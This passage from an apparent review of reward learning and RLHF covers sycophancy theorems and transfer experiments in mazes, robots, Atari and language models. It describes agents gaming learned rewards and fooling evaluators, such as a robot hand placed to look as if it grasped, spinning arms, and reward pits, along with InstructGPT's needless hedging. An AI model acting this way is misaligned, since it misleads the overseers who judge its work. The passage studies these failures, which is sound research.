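Identifying the reward is only half of RLHF. Shapira and colleagues take a reward as given and calculate what optimising it does to sycophancy. They start from the formula given earlier for the best policy, which multiplies each reply's original probability by e^(reward / β). Write s for 1/β, the strength of optimisation, and Z for the average of e^(s × reward) over the replies of the base model, meaning the model before this training. For any property g of a reply that one can measure, the first theorem is

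change in the average of g = Cov(g, e^(s × reward)) / Z

The covariance is positive if replies with more of the property tend to have higher rewards, after the exponential has stretched the scale. When g is simply whether the reply agrees with the user's false belief, this becomes

change in the probability of agreeing = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is the base probability of agreeing, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(s × reward) among agreeing and correcting replies.

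Suppose the model agrees 40% of the time, agreeing replies score 0.5 and corrections score 0. That gap corresponds to 62% of raters preferring agreement. With a strength s of 2, m₁ is e^(2 × 0.5), or about 2.72, and m₀ is 1. Z is 0.4 × 2.72 + 0.6 × 1, or about 1.69. The probability of agreeing rises by 0.4 × 0.6 × 1.72 / 1.69, or about 0.24, to 0.64. If the model had agreed only 1% of the time, the same reward and strength would have raised that rate to 2.7%.

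The difference comes from the factor p(1 − p), which is 0.24 in the first case and about 0.01 in the second. A model that almost always corrects the user gives few agreeing replies for training to reinforce, so its confidence protects it if it stays confident after hearing the user's opinion. This protection is limited, because training multiplies the odds of agreeing by 2.72 in both cases. With s at 10, it would multiply them by 148 and raise the second model's chance of agreeing from 1% to 60%.

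Under weak optimisation, sycophancy grows if and only if agreeing replies have a higher average reward than corrections. Stronger optimisation gives more weight to the highest-scoring replies, which can reverse the result. For example, if all agreeing replies score 1, while 90% of corrections score 0 and the other 10% score 5, agreement has the higher average, so weak optimisation increases it. But at an optimisation strength of s = 1, a model that originally agreed 40% of the time would agree only about 10% of the time, because the corrections that score 5 become much more likely.

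A similar theorem covers best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes N replies and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. If U is the share of the base model's replies that score no higher than a given reply, best-of-N multiplies that reply's probability by N × U^(N − 1). With N at 16, a reply at the 90th percentile becomes 3.3 times as likely, and a median reply almost disappears. Agreement becomes more common if agreeing replies are overrepresented among those with the highest scores.

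### From biased raters to a penalty

Shapira and colleagues next ask when raters' choices produce a reward that favours agreement. If the Bradley-Terry model fits, the average reward for agreeing replies minus that for corrections equals the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing reply, averaged over all pairs of an agreeing reply and a correction. This average can be negative even when raters prefer agreement more often than not. For example, if agreeing replies win 60% of the time in nine-tenths of the pairs and 1% of the time in the rest, perhaps because some agreeing replies are absurd, they win 54% of the time overall. But the average log-odds are about −0.09, so the reward slightly favours correction. If the Bradley-Terry model fits poorly, the theorem guarantees a reward for agreement only when raters' bias towards agreement is large enough to outweigh the model's error.

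They also conjecture that the bias is worst when people rate replies to their own prompts, because a rater who shares the misconception will tend to prefer the reply that repeats it. The Chatbot Arena votes on bad moral claims fit this idea. But the crowdworkers behind HH-RLHF also rated replies in their own conversations, and they showed much less of this preference.

To stop training from increasing sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues subtract a penalty from every reply that agrees with a false belief:

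penalty = (1/s) × ln(m₁ / m₀), or 0 if that is negative

In the worked example the penalty is 0.5, equal to the advantage that agreement had, and the probability of agreeing returns to 40%. Of all policies that agree no more than the original model, the resulting policy is closest to the one ordinary RLHF would have produced. But the penalty only prevents an increase, so an already sycophantic model stays sycophantic. Using it also requires a reliable way to detect agreement and identify false beliefs. Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty, though they cite an earlier experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement reduced sycophancy under best-of-N.

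They did test how often reward models score agreement with the user above accuracy. The prompts used questions from datasets including TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, with the user suggesting a wrong answer or challenging the model's first one. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 replies when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. Three public reward models, DeBERTa-v3, OpenLLaMA-3B and Beaver-7B, scored the replies. The supportive replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts, and the larger reward models did no better.

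A Llama 3 model then answered the same prompts with best-of-N. As N grew, it became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward had favoured agreement and less so on the others. A version of the model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the original. Because the same reward model measured the gap and picked the replies, the best-of-N result is close to what the theorem guarantees. But it does show that scores for replies written on instruction can predict changes in a different model's ordinary replies. The 30–40% figure is less certain, since replies written to support the user may also have been warmer or more assertive, and the reward models may have scored those qualities highly rather than the agreement.

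### The case for prohibitions

In *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, Cheng (2026) argues that no amount of preference data can remove sycophancy. Which reply is better depends on the user's knowledge and purpose, and on accuracy, tone, detail and much else, all of which interact, but a choice between two replies records only one bit. The model still learns agreement with the user from these choices, because agreement is a simple feature that goes along with perceived quality. Cheng thinks prohibitions such as "do not fabricate citations" avoid this problem because each one is separate and checkable, and adding more can only narrow what the model may do. Cheng concludes that training should concentrate on what people reject.

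The argument holds for data in which agreement and quality always coincide, but not for preference data in general. One bit carries little information about a rater's values, but under the assumptions of Skalse and colleagues, bits from different pairs together determine almost the whole reward. Pairs in which the agreeable reply is wrong and the disagreeable one is right separate agreement from quality, just as the large blue box separates size from colour. The penalty leads to a similar conclusion. It acts as a prohibition on endorsing false beliefs, but it works by adjusting a reward learned from preferences and keeps everything else in that reward.

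Cheng has a stronger case when raters cannot tell that the agreeable reply is wrong. More varied pairs would then only describe their mistake more precisely. The penalty avoids this because it uses outside knowledge of which beliefs are false. But asking "what is wrong with this reply?" does not supply that knowledge either, because a rater who shares the user's misconception will miss the error under both questions.

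Cheng's main experimental evidence is that penalising wrong answers, without rewarding right ones, can match standard reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. These problems have checkable answers, so the result shows that penalties alone can be enough when they are accurate. It does not compare human prohibitions with human preferences. Another difficulty is that a model can obey any list of prohibitions by saying nothing useful. Cheng accepts that helpfulness, creativity and tone may still need positive preferences, and proposes prohibitions for safety, factual accuracy and consistency.

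### Learners that cannot represent the answer

Ratings that identify the right reward help only if the learner can represent it. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) analyses a learner that treats honesty and agreement as opposite ends of one scale, so it must believe that their approval rates add up to 100%. Suppose the true rates are 70% for agreement and 80% for honesty. A learner that always agrees sees 70% approval, infers that honesty would get only 30%, and keeps agreeing. One that is always honest sees 80% approval and stays honest. Honesty is the only stable outcome if it gets approval more than half the time and agreement gets it less than half the time. This shows how sycophancy could persist even when raters prefer honesty, but the single scale is an assumption, and a large language model may well represent honesty and agreement separately.

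The covariance theorem avoids assumptions of this kind by leaving the network out. It treats the best distribution of replies to each prompt as if training on one prompt had no effect on any other. A real network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training on one prompt can affect its replies to others. Whether ratings on history questions make it more sycophantic about medicine depends on what it learned from those ratings. It could have learned to check the facts, to agree, or to predict the rater. The theorem predicts how behaviour changes on a prompt once the rewards for its replies are known, but networks that have formed quite different concepts can all fit that prediction.

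## Transfer tests with agents in grid worlds, games and simulated robots

An experimenter can try to find out which concept an agent has formed by changing its surroundings and watching what it does. This is easier in a maze or a video game than in conversation, because the experimenter knows the right behaviour and controls everything else. The most direct such test used agents that people had trained to cross a maze.

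### Learning a goal or a route

The shortest route through Knox and Stone's 30-tile maze takes 19 steps. Online workers watched a simulated robot take a step every 0.8 seconds and pressed one key to reward it and another to punish it. They were told to teach the robot to find the water as fast as possible, using any method they liked. In this version of the maze, reaching the goal sent the robot back to the start.

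The learning algorithm, VI-TAMER, takes TAMER's model of the trainer's reward and plans with it by a standard method called value iteration. The agent keeps an estimate V of how much discounted reward it can collect from each tile, and repeatedly updates it:

V(tile) ← highest value, over all moves, of [predicted reward for the move + γ × V(next tile)]

The program sweeps through the whole maze about 40 times between steps, so the plan keeps up with the trainer's latest feedback.

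The discount factor γ determines whether an agent can learn a goal from ratings. Suppose a trainer's feedback amounts to 1 for stepping onto the goal and 0 for everything else. Ignoring rewards from later laps, with γ at 0.99 a tile one step from the goal is worth 1, a tile two steps away 0.99, and the start 0.83. Values rise towards the goal from every part of the maze, including tiles the agent has never visited. If a wall appears, the agent can use the same rewards to compute new values that lead around it. With γ at 0.7 the start is worth only 0.0016, so a small error in the reward model could hide the rise in values. With γ at 0 later rewards don't count, so there is no rise to follow and the agent can use only the trainer's rating of each separate move.

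Trainers could also use the keys to mark each step on their preferred route as right and every other step as wrong. Rewards given this way specify only a route, whatever the value of γ. Some participants said they trained roughly this way, so the algorithm did not guarantee that agents would learn the goal.

Knox and Stone tested only agents that had learned the task, defined as reaching the goal five times in under 300 steps. In an off-path test, they started each agent from each of ten tiles off the best route and gave it 100 steps to reach the goal. With γ at 0.99, 18 of 19 agents succeeded from every tile, and agents with lower values of γ succeeded less often. In a blocked-path test, they blocked the best route with an obstacle two tiles below the goal. Nine of the 19 agents with γ at 0.99 found another way to the goal, compared with one of 14 with γ at 0.9, one of 12 with γ at 1, and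 none with γ below 0.9.

During training, success rates had been about the same for all values of γ below 1, so they did not predict this difference. The gap between 9 of 19 and 1 of 14 is unlikely to be due to chance (Fisher's exact test gives p ≈ 0.02). But Knox and Stone point out that agents with different values of γ may have visited the test tiles more or less often during training, and that some of the advantage in the off-path test could come from that experience.

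The off-path test is weaker evidence for another reason. An agent that had learned only to value the praised route could walk back to it from a nearby tile and follow it to the goal. The blocked-path test is harder to pass that way because part of the route is missing. Even there, an agent might head for the goal partly because reaching it returns the agent to the start, where it can collect praise for another lap. Such an agent would have learned where the goal is and how to reach it, but would value it as a source of approval.

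Unlike most agents, these also knew where every move would take them, and their maze was small enough to plan over completely. When Knox and Stone tried an algorithm that concentrated its planning on tiles near the agent, the median time to first reach the goal rose from 70 steps to 250. They suspect that mostly positive feedback made the familiar tiles look better than unexplored ones, whose values were still zero. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) adds a test with the simulated car in the valley. Sending the car back to the start after each success helped, but performance still fell steadily as γ rose above 0.7. Knox and Stone recommend that current applications ignore future reward and leave far-sighted learning to research.

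*RENEW* (2026) reports that in simple simulated worlds, an agent trained only on preference labels needed about a million of them to predict the effects of its actions as well as one trained directly on 1,000 examples of those effects. But 1,600 labels were enough to reduce an existing world model's errors in regions that an agent might exploit. This fits the idea that ratings are better at adjusting existing knowledge than at supplying it.

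Agents trained without human feedback can also have trouble when they leave their usual route. *Breaking Habits* (2025) studies ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an agent's own habits create misleading correlations between what it observes and the reward it gets. For example, an agent that always reaches its destination through the same corridor has no experience that shows whether the reward depends on the corridor or the destination. The paper shows, in theory and in three simple environments, that training on an action's advantage over the agent's usual behaviour weakens these correlations.

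### When the rater leaves

The maze trainers gave feedback for as long as the agents were learning. In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) studied an agent that keeps learning after its rater stops giving feedback. The rater, a program that simulates a caregiver, gives the agent 0.4 points whenever it reaches a green square in a five-by-five grid. The agent loses 0.045 points for each forward step. The agent, the square and three obstacles are placed at random in each episode.

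An ordinary reinforcement learner became good at the task over 6,000 episodes. When the caregiver left and training continued, its performance quickly fell to zero. The agent still lost points for walking and no longer received rewards to offset them, so the best policy was to stop. It had learned how to reach the square, but the behaviour depended on continued rewards.

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner then gave the agent an internal reward model. While the caregiver is present, a neural network learns to predict the caregiver's reward from the current situation and action. After the caregiver leaves, the network's predictions replace that reward. With this model, the agent kept performing as well as one whose caregiver had stayed.

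In a harder test, agents trained with one obstacle then faced five, and learned for another 6,000 episodes from the internal reward alone. They did significantly better than agents whose learning had stopped after the one-obstacle phase. Their scores did not differ significantly from those of agents that still had the caregiver (p = 0.32), though with only ten runs a modest difference could have gone undetected. The result suggests that a reward model can transfer to new situations before a policy does, because the reward model only has to detect that a move reaches the square, whereas the policy has to produce a whole sequence of moves around obstacles.

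The internal model needed enough feedback to be reliable. When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained it on a twelfth of the data, the agent's internal reward rose after the caregiver left, but the number of goals it reached fell. The agent had found loops that the reward model mistakenly scored highly. These loops resemble the positive reward cycles in the dog experiments, except that they come from the model's errors rather than from people's praise.

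This caregiver also rewarded only the outcome and never progress towards it, which people seldom do. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner discuss this difference for another of their tasks, in which the agent must move a boulder so that a second player can reach a goal. Their caregiver rewarded the agent only when the second player arrived, and the agent went on helping after the caregiver had left. A person might more naturally reward the agent for moving the boulder, and an agent that took this reward literally would learn that moving boulders is the goal. To avoid this, the agent would need some way to tell approval of a useful step from approval of the final result.

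### Accurate reward models and failing robots

Tien and colleagues tested reward models on three simulated robot tasks: moving an arm to a target, feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a patient's arm. A program generated the preferences by comparing pairs of movements using the task's true reward, so the labels in the main experiment contained no human mistakes or tastes. Each reward model learned from 52,326 comparisons. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

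| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success of policy trained on learned reward | Success of policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the unsuccessful policy scored higher under the learned reward than the successful one, so poor training of the policies does not explain the failures. For the feeding robot, the unsuccessful policy scored 277 and the successful one 124.

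The reward model's accuracy was high because the new comparisons came from the same source as the old ones. The researchers produced examples by replacing some of a competent robot's actions with random ones. The reward model could rank these movements well and still be badly wrong about behaviour that none of them contained. Training a policy to maximise the reward revealed this without any change to the environment, because such training favours any behaviour that scores high, and here that behaviour was outside the training data.

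The feeding robot's error is easy to reconstruct. The spoon should end up at the patient's mouth, so the true reward falls with the distance between them. In nearly all the examples, the spoon approached from the front. There, distance and signed difference are the same thing, where signed difference means position in front of the mouth minus position behind it. With invented numbers:

| Position of the spoon | Minus the distance | Minus the signed difference |
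|---|---|---|
| 10 cm in front of the mouth | −10 | −10 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 |
| 10 cm behind the mouth | −10 | +10 |

The reward model learned something close to the last column. It correctly scored feeding the patient above spilling food, but it gave even higher scores to moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head.

The reaching robot failed because of distractor features, which are inputs irrelevant to the task. Fast joint movement happened to correlate with slightly higher reward in the examples, and the reward model learned this correlation. The policy then folded the arm and spun it at speeds not seen in the examples. When Tien and colleagues removed the distractors from the reward model's input, performance improved drastically, and it worsened almost in proportion to the number they left in. Removing distractors did not help the feeding robot, because its misleading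 feature, the position of the spoon relative to the mouth, was one it needed for the task.

Scratching was difficult for a different reason, because it depends on a combination of contact, movement and limited force. The reward model had all the necessary measurements, but it still didn't learn to reward successful scratching when researchers added more comparisons, used a larger network or removed distractors. Performance rose sharply when they added an input that indicated whether the robot had scratched the itch. The model could then learn from the ratings to reward that input, which was much easier than learning to detect scratching from joint angles and forces.

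Missing information also harmed reward learning more than control. When the feeding robot's reward model had no information about the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled its contents, and success fell from 97% to 4%. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so only the reward model needed that information, to learn what the comparisons were about.

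More accurate reward models did not always produce better policies. In experiments with errors in the preferences, some reward models with 99.5% accuracy produced worse policies than others with 98.5%. Tien and colleagues also tried penalising policies for leaving the range of the training data, which is loosely similar to the penalty in RLHF. Performance became even worse, because the extra term gave the policy another learned score to exploit. They think other penalties might still work.

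### Changing the colour of the cubes

Hwang and colleagues changed a cue directly. Their simulated robot arm had to pick up, push, pull or place the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube was always red in the picking and pulling tasks and always blue in the other two. The researchers then swapped the colours and measured how often the reward model still gave a higher score to handling the larger cube. The results for picking varied with the input and the training:

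| Training of the reward model | Original colours | Swapped colours |
|---|---|---|
| Picking only, with measurements as input | 98.0% | 54.0% |
| Picking only, with images as input | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| All four tasks, with images | 86.7% | 53.3% |
| All four tasks, with images and stated reasons | 98.0% | 96.0% |

The first row is close to what a model would score by weighting size and colour equally, as in the earlier toy box example. With images, the model mostly followed colour and chose the wrong cube. Colour is presumably easier to extract from an image than relative size, so the form of the input can determine which of two equally accurate explanations a network learns.

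Training on all four tasks raised accuracy from 16.7% to 53.3% even without reasons, probably because no single colour was right in every task. Larger datasets helped much less. When Hwang and colleagues increased the number of comparisons from 200 to 2,000 per task in the version with measurements, the standard methods improved only marginally. Their own method, which uses the reason "the cube is larger", reached 91.3% on swapped colours in the picking task. It also worked fairly well (78.3%) when only a quarter of the 1,000 comparisons per task came with a reason.

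A program supplied both the preferences and the reasons, and in the cube tasks the reason always named the correct feature. The experiment therefore shows that a network can use a correct explanation well. People might leave out the real reason for a choice or not know it, and Hwang and colleagues list unreliable reasons as a limitation.

### Training a new agent on an old reward

If a reward model has captured the task, a new agent should be able to learn the task from it. This is a demanding test because the original agent may have had a lot of help. Its reward model changed as the agent improved, and new ratings corrected the agent's mistakes as they arose.

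Christiano and colleagues tested training without those corrections by collecting comparisons only at the beginning. In Pong, the agents sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same pattern. The reward model had learned only part of the game from the early clips, and the agent maximised the reward for that part.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, took the reward models from their most successful agents in nine games, froze them and used them to train new agents from scratch. The new agents did not do significantly better than the originals in any game, even though the reward models were already trained, and they did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. As training went on, the predicted reward rose while the actual score collapsed,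 because the agents had found behaviour that the reward model scored too highly.

The original agents sometimes began to exploit errors too, but this did not last. Once an agent did something useless often enough, clips of it appeared among the comparisons and the reward model learned to score it lower. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only when feedback had stopped, and they conclude that continuing feedback effectively prevents it in these games. An agent's success under continuing feedback is therefore poor evidence that its reward model represents the task, since the feedback may only be correcting each error as the agent discovers it.

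In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) used synthetic preferences to investigate the causes of such failures. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, they varied how much the original agent practiced between rounds of comparisons and kept the number of comparisons the same. More practice improved the original agent but made new agents trained on the frozen reward worse. The likely reason is that a skilled agent produces mostly good runs. Its reward model was therefore trained on few comparisons involving the bad or mediocre runs typical of a beginner, and was a poor guide for one.

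A smaller experiment shows the same kind of gap. An agent earned reward for staying in one of two rooms joined by a doorway. The original agents mostly stayed in the correct room, so the comparisons contained little information about the other room, and a single reward network sometimes assigned very high rewards there by accident. When new agents were trained on single networks, some did much better than the originals and almost as many did much worse, earning almost no true reward. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five reward networks, the accidental peaks became smaller and every new agent did at least as well as its predecessor. The original agents had performed about equally well with one network or five, so the problem was not visible in their behaviour.

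McKinney and colleagues argue that a method whose reward works only for the agent it was trained alongside has learned a policy rather than a reward function, and that the reward merely helped it do so. They caution that their environments are simple and that the remedies may not carry over to larger systems. For instance, extra practice had no clear effect in their grid worlds.

### Conditions that favoured the goal

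These tests change different things, so a failure in one does not have the same meaning as a failure in another.

| Test | Held fixed | Changed | Source of the ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with a blocked path | Goal and nearly all of the learned reward | Available route | People |
| Grid with more obstacles | Goal and learned reward | Layout, and the presence of the caregiver | Program |
| Reaching, feeding and scratching robots | Task and learned reward | Behaviour the policy discovers | Program |
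| Cubes with swapped colours | Task and learned reward | One cue | Program |
| New agents in Atari and HalfCheetah | Task and learned reward | The agent and its stage of learning | Program |

Only the colour swap identifies a particular cue. The blocked path tests whether an agent can use what it has learned when its usual actions no longer work, but an agent could fail because it had not learned the goal or had planned badly. Training a new agent shows that something is wrong with the reward but not which feature is responsible.

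The range of situations that the ratings covered best separates the successes from the failures. The simulated caregiver's agents saw a new random layout in every episode, and their reward model transferred. The failures occurred in situations the ratings had not covered, such as behind the patient's head, in the other room, or in the early stages of learning to run. This agrees with the theory that comparisons do not determine the reward in situations they do not cover. But the ratings also have to cover the right combinations of features, as thousands of extra cube comparisons with the same colours added little.

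Looking further ahead has a less consistent effect. It let the maze agents find a new path to the goal, but it also helps an agent find any error in the reward. Knox and Stone added a pit to the maze and ended the episode whenever the agent reached the pit or the goal. With γ at 0.99, agents that planned mainly around their current position were more likely to reach the goal at least ten times during training than agents that planned over the whole maze (p = 0.04). Knox and Stone suspect that the weaker planners were less likely to discover positive reward cycles. Planning therefore helps an agent reach the goal only if the reward model's highest values lead there.

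### Programmed raters and human ones

Programmed ratings make these experiments cheap and their results easier to interpret. If a reward model fails after learning from perfect comparisons, rater error can't be the cause. But when the rater is always right, an experiment can't show whether an agent has learned the task or learned to predict the rater. Of the experiments in the table, only the maze used live human feedback, and its trainers could see everything that mattered.

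Ibarz and colleagues also used human raters in some of their Atari experiments. In most games the results were similar to those with programmed labels, but in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong they were clearly worse. Although the raters were told to judge only the outcome visible in each clip, they tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. This created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where the agent repeated fruitless movements that looked like progress. In Montezuma's Revenge the raters also penalised dying, which does not lower the game's score. It is reasonable for a person to dislike dying in the game, which shows that the official score is only one version of the task.

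Rewarding apparent progress can also be useful. In the racing game Enduro, Christiano and colleagues found that an agent trained on human ratings drove better than one trained on the game's own score using the same learning algorithm. The algorithm rarely overtook a car by chance, so the score gave it little to learn from, while people rewarded any progress towards overtaking. In a separate experiment, the researchers taught the agent to keep level with other cars by rating it themselves. It managed this for much of the game but became confused when the background changed, so human feedback did not prevent it from depending on scenery.

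Raters can also misjudge what they see. OpenAI's 2017 announcement of this method described a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. Raters approved the attempt based on the camera view, but a program with access to the object's position would have marked it as a failure.

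## Transfer tests with language models and reward models

Transfer tests for language models usually use new text, such as other topics, another language or requests from other people. The right answer is harder to define than in a maze, so most experimenters have a person, or a language model in place of a person, judge whether the model succeeded. These tests can show that training on ratings carries over to new text, but they are less able to show whether the model has learned the task or what raters like.

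### From Reddit posts to news articles

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained language models to summarise Reddit posts. They first trained the models to imitate summaries that users had written, then used RLHF with about 65,000 comparisons between pairs of summaries. The researchers trained the raters, answered their questions and checked their work. The raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73%).

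They then had the models summarize news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail without further training. Raters scored the summaries from 1 to 7.

| Source of the news summaries | Average length in characters | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Model with pretraining only | 142 | 4.60 |
| Model that imitated Reddit summaries | 127 | 4.41 |
| The same, followed by RLHF on Reddit summaries | 175 | 5.25 |
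| Model that imitated news summaries | 300 | 5.40 |
| Highlights published with the articles | 314 | 5.54 |
| First three sentences of each article | 475 | 6.23 |

Imitating Reddit summaries did not improve the model's news summaries, while RLHF on Reddit raised their rating by 0.84 points, so the ratings evidently taught the model something the examples had not. Part of the gain came from length. Stiennon and colleagues estimate that another 100 characters was worth 0.38 points to the imitating model and 0.87 to the model with RLHF. The summaries grew by 48 characters, so length would account for between a fifth and a half of the gain.

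The highlights are also a weak standard, so a model can come close to them without summarising news very well. Raters preferred the first three sentences of the article to the highlights. The researchers examined 20 cases where this preference was strong and found that 13 of the highlights left out a key point and 10 contained information missing from the article.

The reward model seemed to transfer even better, but much of its apparent success on news could come from a preference for longer summaries, or for the fuller coverage that length allows. On pairs of news summaries, the larger version agreed with raters 66.5% of the time, and raters agreed with one another 66.9% of the time. Always choosing the longer summary would have matched the raters in 62.4% of cases. On Reddit summaries, the reward model agreed with raters 69.7% of the time and the length rule 56.9%, so the model's lead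 over the rule fell from about 13 points on Reddit to 4 on news.

Other tests suggest that the reward model did respond to content, at least on Reddit. In 97% of cases, it scored the original summary above a version with the people's roles swapped. When raters made small improvements to summaries, it scored the improved version higher almost as often as other people preferred it (82.8% against 84.1%), although it did worse when the improvement made the summary shorter. No similar test covered news, so it's unclear how much of this sensitivity transferred.

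### Instructions in other languages and in code

InstructGPT was a broader and less controlled test. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine replies to each of some 33,000 prompts. Over 96% of the data was in English, but the finished model could often follow instructions in other languages and answer questions about computer code.

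In one example, the prompt asks in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece. GPT-3, the model before training on human feedback, responds with more requests for stories. InstructGPT writes the story in French. This suggests that InstructGPT had learned something more general than how to answer English requests.

Ouyang and colleagues chose prompts that illustrated this and did not measure how often it happened. They also found that InstructGPT often answered in English when the instruction was in another language. The improvement is hard to credit to the ratings, because before RLHF InstructGPT had learned to imitate answers written by people, and that stage alone might explain it. GPT-3 could already write French and discuss code if users prompted it carefully, so training may only have made existing abilities easier to use.

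To measure transfer to new raters, Ouyang and colleagues divided their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted 69.6% of the new group's choices, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on, so they had clearly learned more than individual raters' quirks. But all the raters had worked from the same instructions, and most were English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. Any taste the raters shared would have transferred to the fifth group just as well as an understanding of the task would.

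Hedging is useful when the answer is uncertain, but InstructGPT carried it over to questions with obvious answers. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that the result couldn't be predicted accurately and listed several possibilities, though the pumpkin would almost certainly burst. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this habit came partly from their instructions to raters to reward humility about uncertain matters. Raters may have rewarded hedging as a result, and the reward model learned to do the same.

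### Preference training under a change of domain

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, repeated the test of transfer from Reddit to news with newer models and a wider range of training methods. They also tested two other changes of domain. Models trained on answers to engineering questions had to answer questions about cooking, and models trained to respond safely to requests about cybercrime received requests about violence and physical harm.

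They started with two pretrained models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, and compared imitating example answers with five ways of training on preferences. DPO, KTO and ORPO learn from a fixed collection of answers. KTO uses answers marked as desirable or undesirable instead of pairs, and ORPO combines learning from pairs with imitation in one stage. PPO and GRPO are algorithms for the reinforcement learning stage of RLHF, in which the policy writes new answers. For summaries and questions, the language model GPT-5-nano judged whether each answer was better than one written by a person.

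With Llama, and with training data only from Reddit, the percentages of summaries that beat the human ones were as follows.

| Training on Reddit data | Reddit | News | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained model) | 45.0 | 16.0 | 29.0 |
| Imitation | 59.6 | 36.1 | 23.5 |
| Imitation, then DPO | 89.9 | 58.1 | 31.8 |
| Imitation, then KTO | 81.1 | 51.1 | 30.0 |
| Imitation, then ORPO | 61.0 | 35.3 | 25.7 |
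| Imitation, then PPO | 44.3 | 59.7 | −15.4 |
| Imitation, then GRPO | 62.6 | 58.8 | 3.8 |

Karouzos and colleagues focus on the differences in the last column and conclude that methods using fixed answers specialise too much in the source domain, while GRPO avoids this. But DPO and GRPO did almost equally well on news. GRPO's difference is smaller because it did much worse on Reddit, so the smaller difference is not much of an advantage.

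A comparison with the imitation model is more informative. DPO improved Reddit summaries by 30 points and news summaries by 22, so most of its gain carried over. PPO improved news summaries by 24 points but made Reddit summaries worse by 15, which is hard to describe as a skill learned on Reddit and then applied to news. Karouzos and colleagues attribute PPO's pattern partly to forgetting and unstable training. Another possibility is that PPO moved the summaries towards a general style that the judge preferred to the published highlights, which Stiennon's raters hadn't liked much either.

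Imitation alone could also improve the news summaries. When the imitation stage included examples from both Reddit and news, the model reached 57.3% on news without any preference training. The outcome also depends on the pretrained model. OLMo's results on Reddit and news differed most, at 91.0% and 60.4%, after it imitated news summaries and was then trained with DPO on Reddit preferences.

In question answering, DPO on engineering questions made almost no difference to Llama's answers about cooking. They beat the human answers 61.5% of the time, compared with 61.4% for the pretrained model's answers. The small difference in performance between domains is therefore not evidence that anything useful transferred.

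Karouzos and colleagues also suspected that the judge was not marking down answers in the wrong style. One model that had learned from engineers explained why vegetables go under a roasting turkey mainly in terms of fat, smoke and the risk of fire. They therefore instructed a second judge to penalise answers that did not suit a cooking forum. The DPO model's score dropped by 3.8 points, which they took as a sign of engineering habits. But the score of a model that had imitated answers from the cooking forum dropped by 3.5, so the stricter judge may have been penalising something other than engineering habits.

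The safety test measured the share of answers that an automatic moderation tool did not flag. Most training on cybercrime examples barely improved this score even for cybercrime. GRPO, for example, raised Llama's score from 38.4% to 43.9% on cybercrime and from 32.9% to 39.5% on violence, so there was little learning that could transfer. KTO with OLMo was an exception. Without an imitation stage, it raised the cybercrime score from 35.9% to 74.5% and the violence score from 48.2% to 76.5%, so safer behaviour in one area did extend to the other. However, the score is a weak measure of understanding, because a model that refused every request would get 100%, the same as a model that could tell which requests were dangerous.

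### Higher scores and less variety

Karouzos and colleagues obtained their highest scores on news with pseudo-labels, preferences assigned without asking anyone. A larger language model summarized each news article, and the researchers marked its summary as better than the original human one. After training to imitate these summaries, Llama beat the published highlights 83.4% of the time. A tenth of the data worked about as well as all of it.

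The summaries also became very similar. The researchers generated 16 summaries for each of 500 articles and calculated how much they differed in meaning, with 0 meaning that they were all alike. The model that had imitated Reddit summaries scored 0.46. DPO on Reddit preferences reduced this to 0.24 and ORPO to 0.32. With pseudo-labels, the methods that use fixed answers scored between 0.07 and 0.08, while PPO and GRPO scored 0.22 and 0.25.

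Less variation can be useful in a summary, and repeated summaries of the same article did contradict one another less. But summaries of unrelated articles were also alike. Articles about food trends, a Greek island and football all received summaries that opened with "The article discusses" and then reported what the author argued or recommended. About 10% of the summaries followed this pattern, almost exactly the larger model's rate, compared with about 0.2% of the human ones.

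The judge looked at one summary at a time and had no reason to object, so its verdicts are weaker evidence of how well the task transferred. Some of the gain from pseudo-labels seems to come from the larger model's general style, because pseudo-labels for Reddit posts raised DPO's score on news from 58.1% to 62.9%. Pseudo-labels for news articles raised it to 78.5%, so most of the gain depended on labeling news articles specifically.

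### Reward models on other people's ratings

A reward model can also be tested on comparisons that someone else collected. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) did this in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, a study of weak-to-strong training, in which a larger model learns from a smaller model's judgements. This setup imitates a future in which people must supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

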